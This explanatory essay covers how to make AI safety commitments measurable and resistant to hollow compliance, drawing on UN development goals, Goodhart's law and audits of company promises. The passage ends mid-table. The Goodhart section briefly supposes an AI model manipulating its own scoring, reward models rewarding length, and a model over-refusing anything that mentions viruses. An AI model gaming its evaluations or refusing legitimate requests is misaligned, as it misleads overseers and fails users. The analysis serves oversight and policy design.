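# How to design measurable AI safety commitments that resist hollow compliance

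## Goals, targets and indicators, from the UN to AI companies

A measurable commitment is a public promise that anyone can check against a stated number, date or threshold. Governments have made such promises about poverty, disease and schooling for decades. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that oversee them, now make similar promises about safety, which may specify hours of testing, a share of computing power or a number of days before release. A promise to test a model for 1,000 hours is worth more than a promise to take safety seriously, because it is easier to tell whether a company has broken it. But the company could also keep that promise with 1,000 hours of careless testing. Hollow compliance means meeting the stated measure without achieving the reduction in risk that the public expects from it.

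The United Nations (UN) set numerical goals of this form for world development at the start of the century and replaced them with a larger set in 2015. Statisticians have followed both sets in detail.

### The parts of one commitment

The fourth of the UN's Millennium Development Goals was to reduce child mortality. The goal states the end sought, without a number. The target, as worded in the UN Statistics Division's *Goals, targets and indicators* (2005), adds one: "Reduce by two thirds, between 1990 and 2015, the under-five mortality rate".

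That line also contains an indicator, a baseline and a deadline. The indicator is the under-five mortality rate, the statistic that decides whether the world has reached the target. UNICEF's *Looking ahead* defines it as the probability of dying between birth and exactly five years of age, per 1,000 live births. Progress is measured from the baseline, 1990, to the deadline, 2015. The rate in 1990 was 90 per 1,000, according to the United Nations' *Goal 4*, so the target works out at 30. By 2015 the rate had fallen 52 per cent, to 43. The world missed the target, although yearly deaths of young children had dropped from 12.7 million to almost 6 million. The World Bank (2015) counted 62 countries that met the target and another 74 that at least halved their rates.

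A commitment also needs a data source, and good data are hard to collect. The best source is a civil register that records every birth and death, but UNICEF finds that only around 60 countries have one that works fully. In most developing countries, interviewers visit households and ask women whether their children are alive. Hill's *Child Mortality Estimation* describes how four international agencies (UNICEF, the World Health Organization, the UN Population Division and the World Bank) have pooled such data since 2004. The agencies fit a statistical model to the data that pass their quality checks. The figure of 43 is therefore an estimate, though a careful one that no single government controls.

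The last part is the consequence of missing the target, and the target's wording doesn't include one. In practice, the miss was followed by a new target of at most 25 deaths per 1,000 in every country by 2030. UNICEF reports that 134 of 200 countries have already met it and that 60 will miss it unless they reduce deaths faster.

### Who wrote the UN's goals

The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) combined two sets of goals. One came from the Millennium Declaration, a broad statement with some numbers and dates that the UN's 189 member states approved in September 2000. The other was a competing list that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had drawn up in 1996. The World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the UN's own Secretary-General had since signed up to it. Hulme (2009), in *The Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, describes the merger. At a meeting in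 Washington in March 2001, Colin Bradford, who had worked on the OECD's list, handed out photocopies of a handwritten table that matched one set to the other. A task force of UN, OECD, World Bank and IMF officials then combined them, and the result appeared that September as a four-page annex to a report by the Secretary-General.

The annex listed 8 goals, 18 targets and 48 indicators. *The Impact and Design of the MDGs* (Manning, 2010) points out that the UN's members never formally endorsed it. In their resolution, they called it only "a useful guide". The structure later grew to 21 targets and 60 indicators.

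Hulme's history shows why choosing indicators should not be treated as clerical work. The Vatican and a few conservative states had kept reproductive health off the list of goals, so its supporters settled for the rate of contraceptive use as an indicator under the goal on HIV/AIDS. The rich countries accepted an eighth goal covering their own duties on aid, trade and debt, with seven targets and 17 indicators. Unlike Goals 1 to 7, Goal 8 had no dates, and many of its indicators had no level to reach. Hulme argues that the OECD countries would agree to a direction but wanted to keep their options open.

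The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which run from 2015 to 2030, partly answered complaints that donors had dictated the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs). This time governments negotiated the text themselves after a worldwide consultation, and 193 states adopted it in September 2015. The founding document, the United Nations' *Transforming our world*, contains 17 goals and 169 targets.

Diplomats wrote those targets, and statisticians then had to find indicators for them. The job went to the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs), whose members are national statistical offices, with international agencies as observers. According to its task team's *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), the group had about nine months, received more than 12,000 comments, and could not reopen a target that proved hard to measure. Its framework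 had 230 indicators at adoption, which the group sorted into tiers by whether a method and data existed. The number was 232 in March 2017, according to MacFeely's *Measuring the Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2020), and 234 in November 2025. MacFeely, a UN statistician, adds that the instruction had been one indicator per target, and that measuring the targets properly would probably take closer to 500.

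Countries face no sanction for missing a target under either set of goals. The United Nations states that the SDGs are not legally binding, and *Transforming our world* makes reviews of progress "voluntary and country-led". In it, leaders responded to the MDG targets that the world was about to miss with a paragraph recommitting themselves to meeting them. Any pressure to meet the targets comes from publicity, aid donors and domestic politics. Five years before the MDG deadline, Manning judged that the MDGs had so far changed political talk more than spending.

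### The numbers in AI commitments

AI companies' promises often refer to evaluations and red-teaming. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and it usually produces a score on a fixed set of tasks. For instance, testers might give a model several hundred questions about laboratory work with viruses and compare its score with that of trained virologists. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail, perhaps by rewording a forbidden request until the model answers it. It produces a list of failures, whose length depends a good deal on how skilled the testers were and how long they had.

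A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and which safeguards they require. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Much of a typical framework consists of "if-then" commitments, under which the company will add stated protections before releasing a model that reaches a stated level of ability at, say, helping to make a weapon. Agreed numbers are less common than frameworks. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* quotes India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, who welcomed evaluations and thresholds when the report came out but complained of "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps".

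The numbers that do appear are mostly of five kinds, and an invented example of each gives the flavour:

- **Effort counts:** "Our testers will spend 1,000 hours red-teaming each new model."
- **Test counts:** "We will run 50 evaluations before every release."
- **Shares of computing power:** "Safety research will receive 10 per cent of our computing power."
- **Thresholds:** "If a model outscores expert virologists on our test, we will restrict access to it."
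- **Waiting periods:** "We will wait 30 days between the end of testing and release."

The first of these comes apart in the same way as the child mortality target, with some pieces missing.

| Part | Child mortality, 1990 to 2015 | 1,000 hours of red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer deaths of young children | Less harm from the model |
| Target | Cut the rate by two thirds | 1,000 hours |
| Indicator | Deaths before age five per 1,000 live births | Hours that testers log |
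| Baseline | 90 per 1,000 in 1990 | None |
| Deadline | 2015 | The release date |
| Data source | Registers and surveys, pooled by four agencies | The company's own records |
| Consequence of a miss | None | None |

The indicator row matters most. Suppose someone wants to learn French. Hours of study are an input measure, which counts effort. Finished exercises are an output measure, which counts completed activities. Whether the learner can hold a conversation is an outcome measure, and it is the only one of the three the learner cares about. Under-five mortality is toward the outcome end of this range, and the Health Data Collaborative classes it as a measure of "impact". Hours of red-teaming are an input measure, like hours of study.

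Enrolment in basic schooling rose in many African countries during the MDG years, but school leavers' reading and arithmetic remained disappointing. Critics blamed a goal that covered enrolment but not learning. Manning is less sure that the goal was the cause, since free schooling was politically attractive anyway and training teachers is slow.

The number in each of the five AI examples is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people want but cannot measure directly. None of the numbers measures harm or the chance of harm.

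### How far the comparison carries

Development goals and AI commitments both use public numbers to stand in for something harder to measure, and there is mostly no penalty for missing them. The law has begun to change that for AI. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary from a British research institute, gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission can start enforcing the EU's AI Act. But most safety promises are still voluntary.

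Little published work compares the two fields directly, so any lesson carried from one to the other is an inference. Inferences about how people draft, meet and evade numerical targets are safer than inferences about how much good the targets do. The lessons also depend on the UN goal. For Goals 1 to 7, officials of international agencies set targets that mainly other people would have to meet. A company that writes its own safety framework is closer to the rich countries that negotiated Goal 8, which left the dates out of commitments they would have to meet themselves.

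The first difference between the two fields is competition. AI developers compete for customers, whereas Kenya loses nothing when Bangladesh vaccinates more children. BISI describes a trade-off between reaching the market quickly and testing thoroughly. A firm that keeps an expensive promise may lose customers to one that does not, so the temptation to meet a target with minimal effort is probably stronger for an AI company than it was for a health ministry.

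Outcomes are also harder to measure for AI safety than for public health. Children die in every country every year, so statisticians can check whether a vaccination drive was followed by fewer deaths. The catastrophes that AI commitments aim to prevent may never have occurred, and a run of quiet years is weak evidence that the precautions work. If the chance of a catastrophe were a constant *p* each year, independent of other years, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, three quiet years would therefore rule out only an annual risk above about 63 per cent, and thirty would rule out only a risk above about 9.5 per cent. The evidence is weaker still in practice, because the risk changes as models change. Smaller harms happen often enough to count, and the IISD, a sustainable development institute, notes that the 2026 safety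 report recommends incident reporting as a source of evidence. But a low number of small incidents may not imply a low chance of a very large one.

Four agencies measure child mortality using a published method, whereas AI developers largely test their own models and report the results themselves. But SDG reviews also rely mainly on official national data, and MacFeely describes governments that insist on this partly to control the message. For corruption and bribery, MacFeely suggests using outside sources because official figures may not exist or may not be trustworthy. A developer reporting on the dangers of its own product seems more like a government reporting on its own corruption than like one counting births.

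The remaining difference is time. Each set of UN goals ran for fifteen years, long enough for mortality surveys conducted every three to five years to be useful. When the SDGs were adopted, 83 indicators had no agreed method, and statisticians needed until 2020 to settle on methods for all of them. AI developers release new models within months of the last. By the time a test becomes an accepted standard, a company may have replaced the model it was designed for. The company may also have rewritten its safety framework, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has done.

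## What hollow compliance is and why numbers invite it

In a simple case of hollow compliance, a company promises 1,000 hours of red-teaming before every release, and its testers spend those hours retyping requests that the model already refuses. The log of hours is accurate and the company has kept its promise, but the model is no safer than before.

Other failures look similar but need different repairs. The table shows how each might happen to the same promise.

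| Case | What the company does | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow compliance | Spends 1,000 hours on requests the model already refuses | A check on the quality of the testing |
| Falsified data | Works 300 hours and logs 1,000 | A check of the log against the payroll |
| Honest failure | Works 700 hours and reports 700 | More testers or more time |
| Target too easy to matter | Works 1,500 hours, as it did before the promise | A higher number |
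| Open abandonment | Announces that it has dropped the promise | A promise that is harder to drop |

An auditor who compares the log with the payroll will catch invented hours but not hollow ones, because someone did work those. If the target is too easy, the testing behind it may still be excellent, and the only problem is that the public overestimates how much the promise added.

Outsiders often can't tell real compliance from hollow compliance because the reported result looks the same. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, a BMJ article on England's National Health Service, lists four possibilities when an organisation reports that it has met its targets. All may be well. The organisation may do well on what officials measure but unacceptably badly on the rest. It may be "hitting the target and missing the point". Or it may have missed the target and used an ambiguity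 to hide this.

The definition is harder to apply when everyone has worked carefully. Suppose skilled testers spend 1,000 hours attacking a chatbot in English and find nothing serious, but a week after release, users get instructions for making a poison by asking in Welsh. This is also hollow compliance, because the company met its measure without reducing risk as much as the public expected. The label may seem unfair to the testers, but it does not accuse anyone of dishonesty. It seems better to leave motive out of the definition, because users face the same danger whether the testers were lazy or unlucky, and outsiders can rarely see motives.

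If the chatbot had no serious flaws in any language, 1,000 hours of careful testing would also leave the risk unchanged. The company's compliance would not be hollow, because the public expected it to find any serious flaws and there were none. Nobody can tell this case from hollow compliance unless the company states in its promise what the hours are for.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

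The best-known explanation of why measures fail comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original statement that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when people start using it to control something. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* traces the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audits in British universities.

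According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the American social scientist Donald Campbell reached the idea behind Goodhart's law independently and before Goodhart. Campbell's law adds that the more people rely on an indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt both the indicator and the activity it measures. In a school, Goodhart's law would mean that test scores no longer show what pupils know, and Campbell's that the teaching also gets worse. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

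Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from its goal, a process neither law explains. They start with a regulator who wants a goal *G* but can see only a measure *M*, and who accepts anything that scores above a cut-off.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If *M* is *G* plus a random error, a very high score usually reflects both real quality and luck. Suppose a developer tests twenty versions of a model for resistance to misuse and releases the top scorer. If true resistance and luck are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, on average only half of the winner's lead over the mean is real. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, treats this as the easiest variant to beat, since a developer who knows the size of the noise can discount the score. Discounting gives a more accurate estimate of the model's safety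 but doesn't make the model safer.

The winner in that example is still safer than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) that whether the winner is safer depends on how often the measure makes very large errors. When such errors are fairly common, the top scorer may be the version with the largest error. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when pushing the measure further doesn't help the goal, and "strong" when it harms the goal.

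*Extremal* Goodhart appears when pressure pushes a measure outside the range where anyone has checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it can withstand. Suppose a set of AI models refuse between 60 and 90 per cent of the dangerous requests on some list, and those that refuse more cause less harm. A developer then trains a new model to refuse 99.9 per cent. It does so by refusing any question that mentions a virus, so hospital staff and security engineers move to a rival product with no safeguards. Because the failure is abrupt, *Embedded Agency* rates this variant as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart.

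*Causal* Goodhart arises when a measure is correlated with a goal, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. Developers with strong safety teams might run more evaluations and also build safer models. If a regulator therefore requires 50 evaluations, developers will run them, but their safety teams will be no stronger than before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem in AI training, where developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in place of human judges. If informative answers also tend to be long, the reward model may learn to favour length, and training will then produce longer answers that are no better.

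*Adversarial* Goodhart requires an adversary whose aims differ from the regulator's. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. If a regulator rewarded an AI company for the number of flaws it fixed before release, the company could likewise leave easy flaws in an early version. It could also train its model on the questions in the regulator's published test. The adversary might also be the AI model itself. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this possibility out because its models were too weak to manipulate their own scoring, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

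Only the adversarial variant needs anyone to work against the regulator, so a commitment can become hollow at a company where everyone means well.

### Work that nobody counts

A number can also draw effort away from work it doesn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied what happens when a principal, who wants work done, can measure only some of the tasks of an agent, who does it. They start from a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

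In one version of the model, the agent divides effort between *t*₁, which nobody can measure, and *t*₂, which the principal can. Both kinds of effort are equally tiring, so the agent's burden depends only on the total, *t*₁ + *t*₂. The agent earns a fixed wage plus a bonus at rate *α* for measured performance. The principal values both tasks, but the job is worth nothing if *t*₁ is zero. The paper's example is a home builder, whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose attention to detail is not.

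Any bonus above zero pays the agent for hours spent on *t*₂ but not for hours spent on *t*₁, so the agent puts every hour into *t*₂ and the job is worthless. With no bonus, the agent doesn't care how the hours are divided and will follow the principal's instructions. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the agent is indifferent to financial risk.

The result assumes that the agent will do some work for a fixed wage, because people take pleasure in work up to a point. That seems reasonable for teachers, but less clearly so for an AI company in a race with its rivals, which might do little safety work that nobody counts. If it would do none, dropping the number gains nothing. The milder, general lesson is that the case for rewarding one task weakens as competing tasks become harder to measure, and strengthens when doing one task makes the other easier.

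Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the measurable tasks to one person and the unmeasurable tasks to another. By analogy, an AI company could have one team run the evaluations it promised and another team, with no quota, investigate odd behaviour.

Governments do not always allow for this. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) studies the English health service in the 2000s, when ministers combined targets with what it calls "an element of terror". It argues that such a system assumes both that part of performance can represent the whole and that gaming does not matter.

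### When cosmetic effort is cheaper

A small model shows when a company would choose hollow compliance on cost alone. Let the indicator be

*I* = *a* + *kg*

where *a* is real safety effort and *g* is cosmetic effort, such as retyping requests that the model already refuses. Each unit of either costs the company 1, and risk falls only with *a*. The factor *k* is the number of points that a unit of cosmetic effort earns, compared with one point for a unit of real effort.

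Suppose *k* = 4 and the target is 100. An honest company meets the target with *a* = 100 and *g* = 0, which costs it 100. A hollow one sets *a* = 0 and *g* = 25, which also scores 100 but costs only 25 and does not reduce the risk.

If an audit detects the cosmetic effort with probability *p*, and detection costs the company *F* in fines or lost business, the expected cost of hollow compliance rises to 25 + *pF*. Honest effort, which costs 100, is cheaper only when *pF* exceeds 75.

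| Chance of detection | Penalty needed for honesty to be cheaper | Expected cost of hollow compliance if *F* = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1 | More than 750 | 75, so cheating pays |
| *p* = 0.5 | More than 150 | 275, so honesty pays |

Mixing real and cosmetic effort doesn't help the company. Any cosmetic effort exposes it to the audit, and once exposed, it saves the most by doing no real work. In practice, auditors probably forgive a little padding, so companies may well mix the two.

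For a target *T*, and *k* of at least 1, the condition becomes *pF* > *T*(1 − 1/*k*). Doubling the target to 200 doubles the saving from cheating to 150, so a higher target needs a stronger audit. A better indicator lowers the threshold that *pF* must exceed. With the target at 100, cutting *k* from 4 to 2 lowers it from 75 to 50, and at *k* = 1 cosmetic effort saves nothing. The threshold also falls if safety work pays for part of itself, for example by preventing costly incidents. With *k* at 4, if each unit of real effort returned 0.25 to the company, *pF* would need to exceed only 50.

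Most voluntary AI commitments carry no fine, so *F* is mainly embarrassment, and *p* must be low wherever outsiders never see the testing. A regulator who can raise neither might put less weight on the indicator. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that when an agent can waste resources manipulating a measure, the best incentive balances the real work it encourages against that waste.

### Institutions that look right

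Cosmetic effort can extend to whole organisations. *Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes "isomorphic mimicry", a term from sociology. An organisation copies the outward form of one that works, and people accept it because of the resemblance, even though it does not do the job.

After violence in the Solomon Islands in the early 2000s, an international mission provided a modern jail and courthouse that cost millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases kept growing. Mozambique reformed its public finances and outscored every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on a donor-designed assessment. But it averaged a B for its laws and procedures and a C for what officials did with them. Officials said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed. In India, a national programme improved school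 buildings and raised enrolment, yet surveys found 48 per cent of rural teachers absent in both 1996 and 2008, although the later figure was preliminary.

Pritchett and colleagues argue that mimicry persists because it suits both ministries and donors. A ministry can win acceptance by getting results or by resembling an admired model, and resembling one is quicker. Donors can count training sessions and reforms by the end of the year, whereas a capable state may take decades to build. One remedy they discuss is "cash on delivery" aid, in which donors let the country choose its method and pay for a result after a third party has verified it.

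They also warn against asking too much of new institutions too soon, which they call "premature load bearing". A government institute with a dozen staff and a duty to examine every new AI model might be in that position, and could end up checking paperwork instead.

The evidence for mimicry is suggestive. The authors chose three cases that they knew well, and they accept that copying is sensible for things like vaccines, which work everywhere. They calculate that the fifteen weakest states would take an average of 672 years at their past pace to reach Singapore's level of capability. That shows how slow progress has been, but not that mimicry is the reason.

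Applying this idea to AI is an inference. A company can publish a safety framework closely modelled on a rival's before it employs anyone who can run the tests the framework describes. Outsiders could look for decisions the framework has changed, such as a release the company delayed because of a test result. If the framework has never changed a decision, the company may have been lucky enough not to need it, but it has not yet shown that the framework works.

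### Eleven studies of the Millennium Development Goals

*The Power of Numbers* (Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein, 2013) summarises the fullest attempt to trace the side effects of the UN's Millennium Development Goals. The project consists of 11 case studies, each on one goal or target. The researchers asked where the target came from, who fought over it, how it affected spending and policy, how it changed the way people thought about the problem, and whether another indicator would have worked better. They looked mainly at global effects and judged them by the human rights and human development principles in the Millennium Declaration.

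All 11 studies found that attention had moved away from other important aims. A 1995 conference in Beijing had agreed on a 13-point programme for women, and the MDG on gender equality sidelined all but one of the points. The target on maternal deaths pushed aside a broader programme on sexual and reproductive health. Child mortality had only three indicators, and one was the share of children vaccinated against measles, although measles caused about 4 per cent of deaths under five. The researchers suspect this indicator was chosen because vaccination is easy.

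Fukuda-Parr and colleagues report less about perverse incentives. Agencies invested in increasingly elaborate models of maternal mortality while the health records that countries needed for planning were neglected. Some studies also found a rise in coercive population control, but the project says only that this may be connected with the MDGs. *MDG Strengths as Weaknesses*, Fukuda-Parr's article for the European think tank ECDPM, gives blunter examples: an incentive to bulldoze slums to meet the slum target, and an incentive to promote weight gain, and eventually obesity, under the hunger target.

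The project also credits the goals with helping to make poverty a global priority and drawing attention to water, sanitation and child survival. The strongest case is HIV treatment. Between 1995–2000 and 2007–2011, average yearly commitments by donor governments to control HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases rose from about $410 million to $5.7 billion, in 2011 dollars. But the direction of cause is uncertain. Nicoli Nattrass, who wrote the HIV study, argues that an existing movement of activists used the MDGs to press its case, and later succeeded in adding a target on access to treatment.

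Other targets had little effect. Fukuda-Parr and colleagues call hunger, employment and the rich countries' own duties under Goal 8 "poor cousins". Agriculture's share of the aid donors assigned to particular sectors fell from 7 to 5 per cent over the same period, and hunger became a top political priority only after the food crisis of 2008. The 2014 journal version of *The Power of Numbers* concludes that target-setting is valuable but "a limited and blunt tool".

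Punam Chuhan-Pole disagreed with parts of this in the World Bank's *Comments on Synthesis Paper* (2014). She objected that the synthesis seemed to blame the MDGs for harm without rigorous evidence, and that several other studies had found little effect on policy. She also wanted it to explain whether different targets would have done better. She thought it overlooked a big achievement of the MDGs, putting the fight against poverty at the centre of the development agenda. She pointed to China, where the poverty rate fell from 60 per cent in 1990 to 12 per cent in 2010, and to the demand for better statistics that the goals had created.

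The objection about evidence is fair, since the case studies couldn't show what would have happened without the MDGs. But the reply has the same problem, because about half of the period of China's progress came before the goals existed. And if the MDGs changed policy as little as the other studies suggest, they can't have distorted it much either. The narrowing of aims is easier to establish, because anyone can compare the 13 points agreed in Beijing with the target that followed. Blaming the MDGs for the reported coercion and bulldozing of slums would require proof of what governments would otherwise have done. The MDGs are therefore better evidence of neglected work than of cheating.

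## Turning a broad promise into something that can be checked

Before anyone can call a company's compliance hollow, they have to establish that it complied, and many promises are too vague for that. A promise is decidable if two strangers who see the same evidence would agree on whether it was kept. "We will test our models thoroughly" is not decidable, because one may think a week of testing is thorough while the other expects a year. "We will publish the results of at least 20 evaluations before each release" is much better because they can count the evaluations, although they might still disagree about whether a trial with 500 customers is a release.

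A company can check a draft promise by asking two people to judge the same set of cases separately. They will sometimes agree by luck, so statisticians often use a measure called Cohen's kappa, which takes the luck out:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two judges review 100 invented cases, each decides that the company kept its promise in 70, and they agree on 80. By chance they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 per cent. Kappa is therefore 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A score that low suggests that the promise's wording needs revising.

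A promise can be checkable and still hollow, like the 1,000 hours of careless red-teaming, but nobody can ever show that a company broke a vague one.

### Politicians first, statisticians second

Only about 30 per cent of the 169 targets in the UN's Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) state a level to reach, according to an estimate cited in the Inter-agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators' March 2026 review for the UN Statistical Commission. One that does is the target of at most 25 child deaths per 1,000 births. A more typical target is to "substantially reduce corruption and bribery in all their forms", which might mean a fall of 10 per cent or of 90 per cent.

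The UN, the European Union's statistics office and a research network called the Sustainable Development Solutions Network each assess progress on the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), but they have no common method. According to IAEG-SDGs, their assessments can differ, particularly where a goal lacks a number, a clear direction or an adequate baseline.

Statisticians had anticipated this problem. While diplomats were drafting the goals, statisticians sent them 29 technical notes, matched possible indicators to the draft targets and advised that targets should be "quantifiable and time-bound". In early 2015, statistical offices in 70 countries also quickly assessed 304 provisional indicators. But much of this work was voluntary or requested at short notice, and the diplomats did not have to act on it. The statisticians then spent their nine months fitting indicators to wording they could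 not change.

Political pressure continued during the technical work. Some governments told their statisticians to oppose indicators on sensitive subjects, and some international agencies lobbied ministries to support indicators that the expert group considered unsound. Outside pressure also did some good. Civil society groups helped get an indicator of deaths in armed conflict included. Such deaths are difficult to count, but leaving them out would have been hard to justify.

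IAEG-SDGs conclude that statisticians should have a formal role from the start. Many of the review's contributors are statisticians who helped build the framework, so the conclusion is unsurprising, but the sequence of events supports it. It is unclear whether 193 governments would have signed a more precise text. The rich countries accepted Goal 8 of the MDGs partly because it had no dates, and some of the vagueness in the SDGs may likewise have been needed to reach agreement. If so, earlier advice from statisticians would have produced fewer targets as well as clearer ones. The review's contributors would probably accept that, since they also think 169 targets were too many.

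AI companies and governments can easily repeat the mistake if leaders announce a commitment at a summit and leave engineers to work out what it means. An engineer present when the commitment is written could at least ask which test would show that the company had failed to meet it.

### Three tiers of readiness

In 2016 the expert group began sorting indicators by whether anyone could actually measure them.

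| Tier | Meaning | At adoption | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | An agreed method exists, and at least half of countries, covering half of the population, regularly produce data in every region where the indicator is relevant | 83 | 165 |
| II | An agreed method exists, but countries do not regularly produce data | 59 | 61 |
| III | No agreed method exists yet | 83 | 0 |
| Mixed | Parts of the indicator fall in different tiers | 5 | 8 |
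| Total | | 230 | 234 |

More than a third of the framework's indicators therefore began with no agreed way to measure them. International agencies, governments and outside experts developed and tested methods, and the agency responsible for an indicator could then ask the group to move it to a higher tier. The group handled almost 100 such requests between 2017 and 2019, and Tier III was empty by 2020.

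This was a real achievement. For instance, there are new international standards for measuring violence against children, and such standards used to take much longer to agree on. The database of SDG statistics grew from 330,000 data points in 2016 to more than 3 million in 2025.

Many countries still lack the data to measure progress towards the goals, even though Tier III is empty and every indicator therefore has an agreed method. For gender equality, cities, climate and peaceful societies, IAEG-SDGs report that less than 30 per cent of the data needed to identify a trend (at least two data points since 2015) exist. Even a Tier I indicator can lack regular data from almost half of the countries in a region. Many of the more complicated indicators still have gaps or rely on proxies.

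Money is part of the reason. A committee can finish writing a method, but somebody has to pay for household surveys again every few years. A 2016 estimate put the cost of producing just the Tier I and Tier II indicators in 144 low- and middle-income countries at $2.8 billion to $3 billion a year. Governments and agencies had expected extra funding once the goals were in place, but most of it never came. The cost estimates also may not have affected which indicators the group chose.

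The Tier III count is also zero partly because of the rules. When the group reviewed the framework in 2025, it refused to consider any new indicator that would have started in Tier III. That was reasonable with five years left, because a method agreed in 2028 would be of little use by 2030. But it meant the count could not rise, however many important things remained unmeasured. The IAEG-SDGs also admits that countries often produce data under pressure for volume and compliance, at the expense of quality and usefulness.

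### Scoring sixteen companies on what they published

The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of indicators that outsiders had to invent after the companies made their promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to red-team their models, share information about risks and protect their model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

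Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. The commitment on weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. They then searched for documents each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 if they did not or if no documents were found.

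The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. On protecting model weights, which had three indicators, the average was only 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored nothing, and the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) shared about eight of the 48 available points.

These scores measure disclosure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company may also have good reasons not to describe its defences to potential attackers, so one that scored zero for weight security could still have strong security. Some of the companies that scored zero mostly do not develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect and the commitment may not have fit them.

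A hypothetical example shows how much we can learn from a score. Suppose half of all companies protect their weights well, and 60 per cent of those publish convincing evidence of it. The other half are careless, but 20 per cent of them publish evidence that looks just as convincing.

- **A company that scores 1** has a 75 per cent chance of protecting its weights well.
- **A company that scores 0** still has a 33 per cent chance.

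The score is useful but far from conclusive. Suppose investors begin to read the scores and careless companies learn which documents earn points. If 60 per cent of them also publish convincing documents, a score of 1 leaves the chance at 50 per cent, where it started. Scoring published evidence works best before companies have much reason to care about their scores, unless someone can check the documents against what the companies do.

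The total also depends on how many indicators each commitment happens to have. Public reporting has seven and weight security has three, so reporting counts for more than twice as much. A company could leave its weights unguarded and still score 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues publish the score for each indicator, so a reader who cares mainly about theft can look at those three alone.

A promise can still be too vague to score after it has been turned into a yes-or-no question. One indicator is whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of its products. It isn't clear whether a team counts as empowered if it can delay a release but not stop one. When the scorers disagreed on questions like this, they wrote more specific criteria as they went along. That is a sensible way to score a vague promise, but a company could fairly object that it never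 agreed to the criteria, which it couldn't do if it had written them itself in 2023.

It was not even clear which models the promises covered. The commitments that seven companies signed in July 2023 applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company whose new model was slightly weaker than the best one on the market had therefore promised nothing about it. For the companies that signed that September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model. This covered new flagship models, but a company could still release a weaker model that the promise did not cover.

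Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state both the goal and the evidence that would show it has been met, fit the kind of company signing, and let the public verify them. For example, each company could report six months later on what it had done. Such a report would take little effort and would have removed much of the doubt about what a score of 0 means, though a score of 1 would still be open to doubt because the company would be writing its own report.

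### What would break the White House accord

The White House obtained another set of promises on 29 September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord has four steps. For each promise described in news reports, the table gives an act that would clearly break it and a question that two strangers could still dispute.

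| Promise | Clear breach | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| "Robust internal controls" that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended | The company has no controls | How good do controls have to be to count as robust? |
| Enough power for oversight staff to stop models hacking into other systems | Nobody has the job | Does a hack break the promise if the staff had the power to prevent it? |
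| An "independent external auditor" that assesses whether the controls work | The company hires no auditor | Who counts as independent, and how often must they look? |
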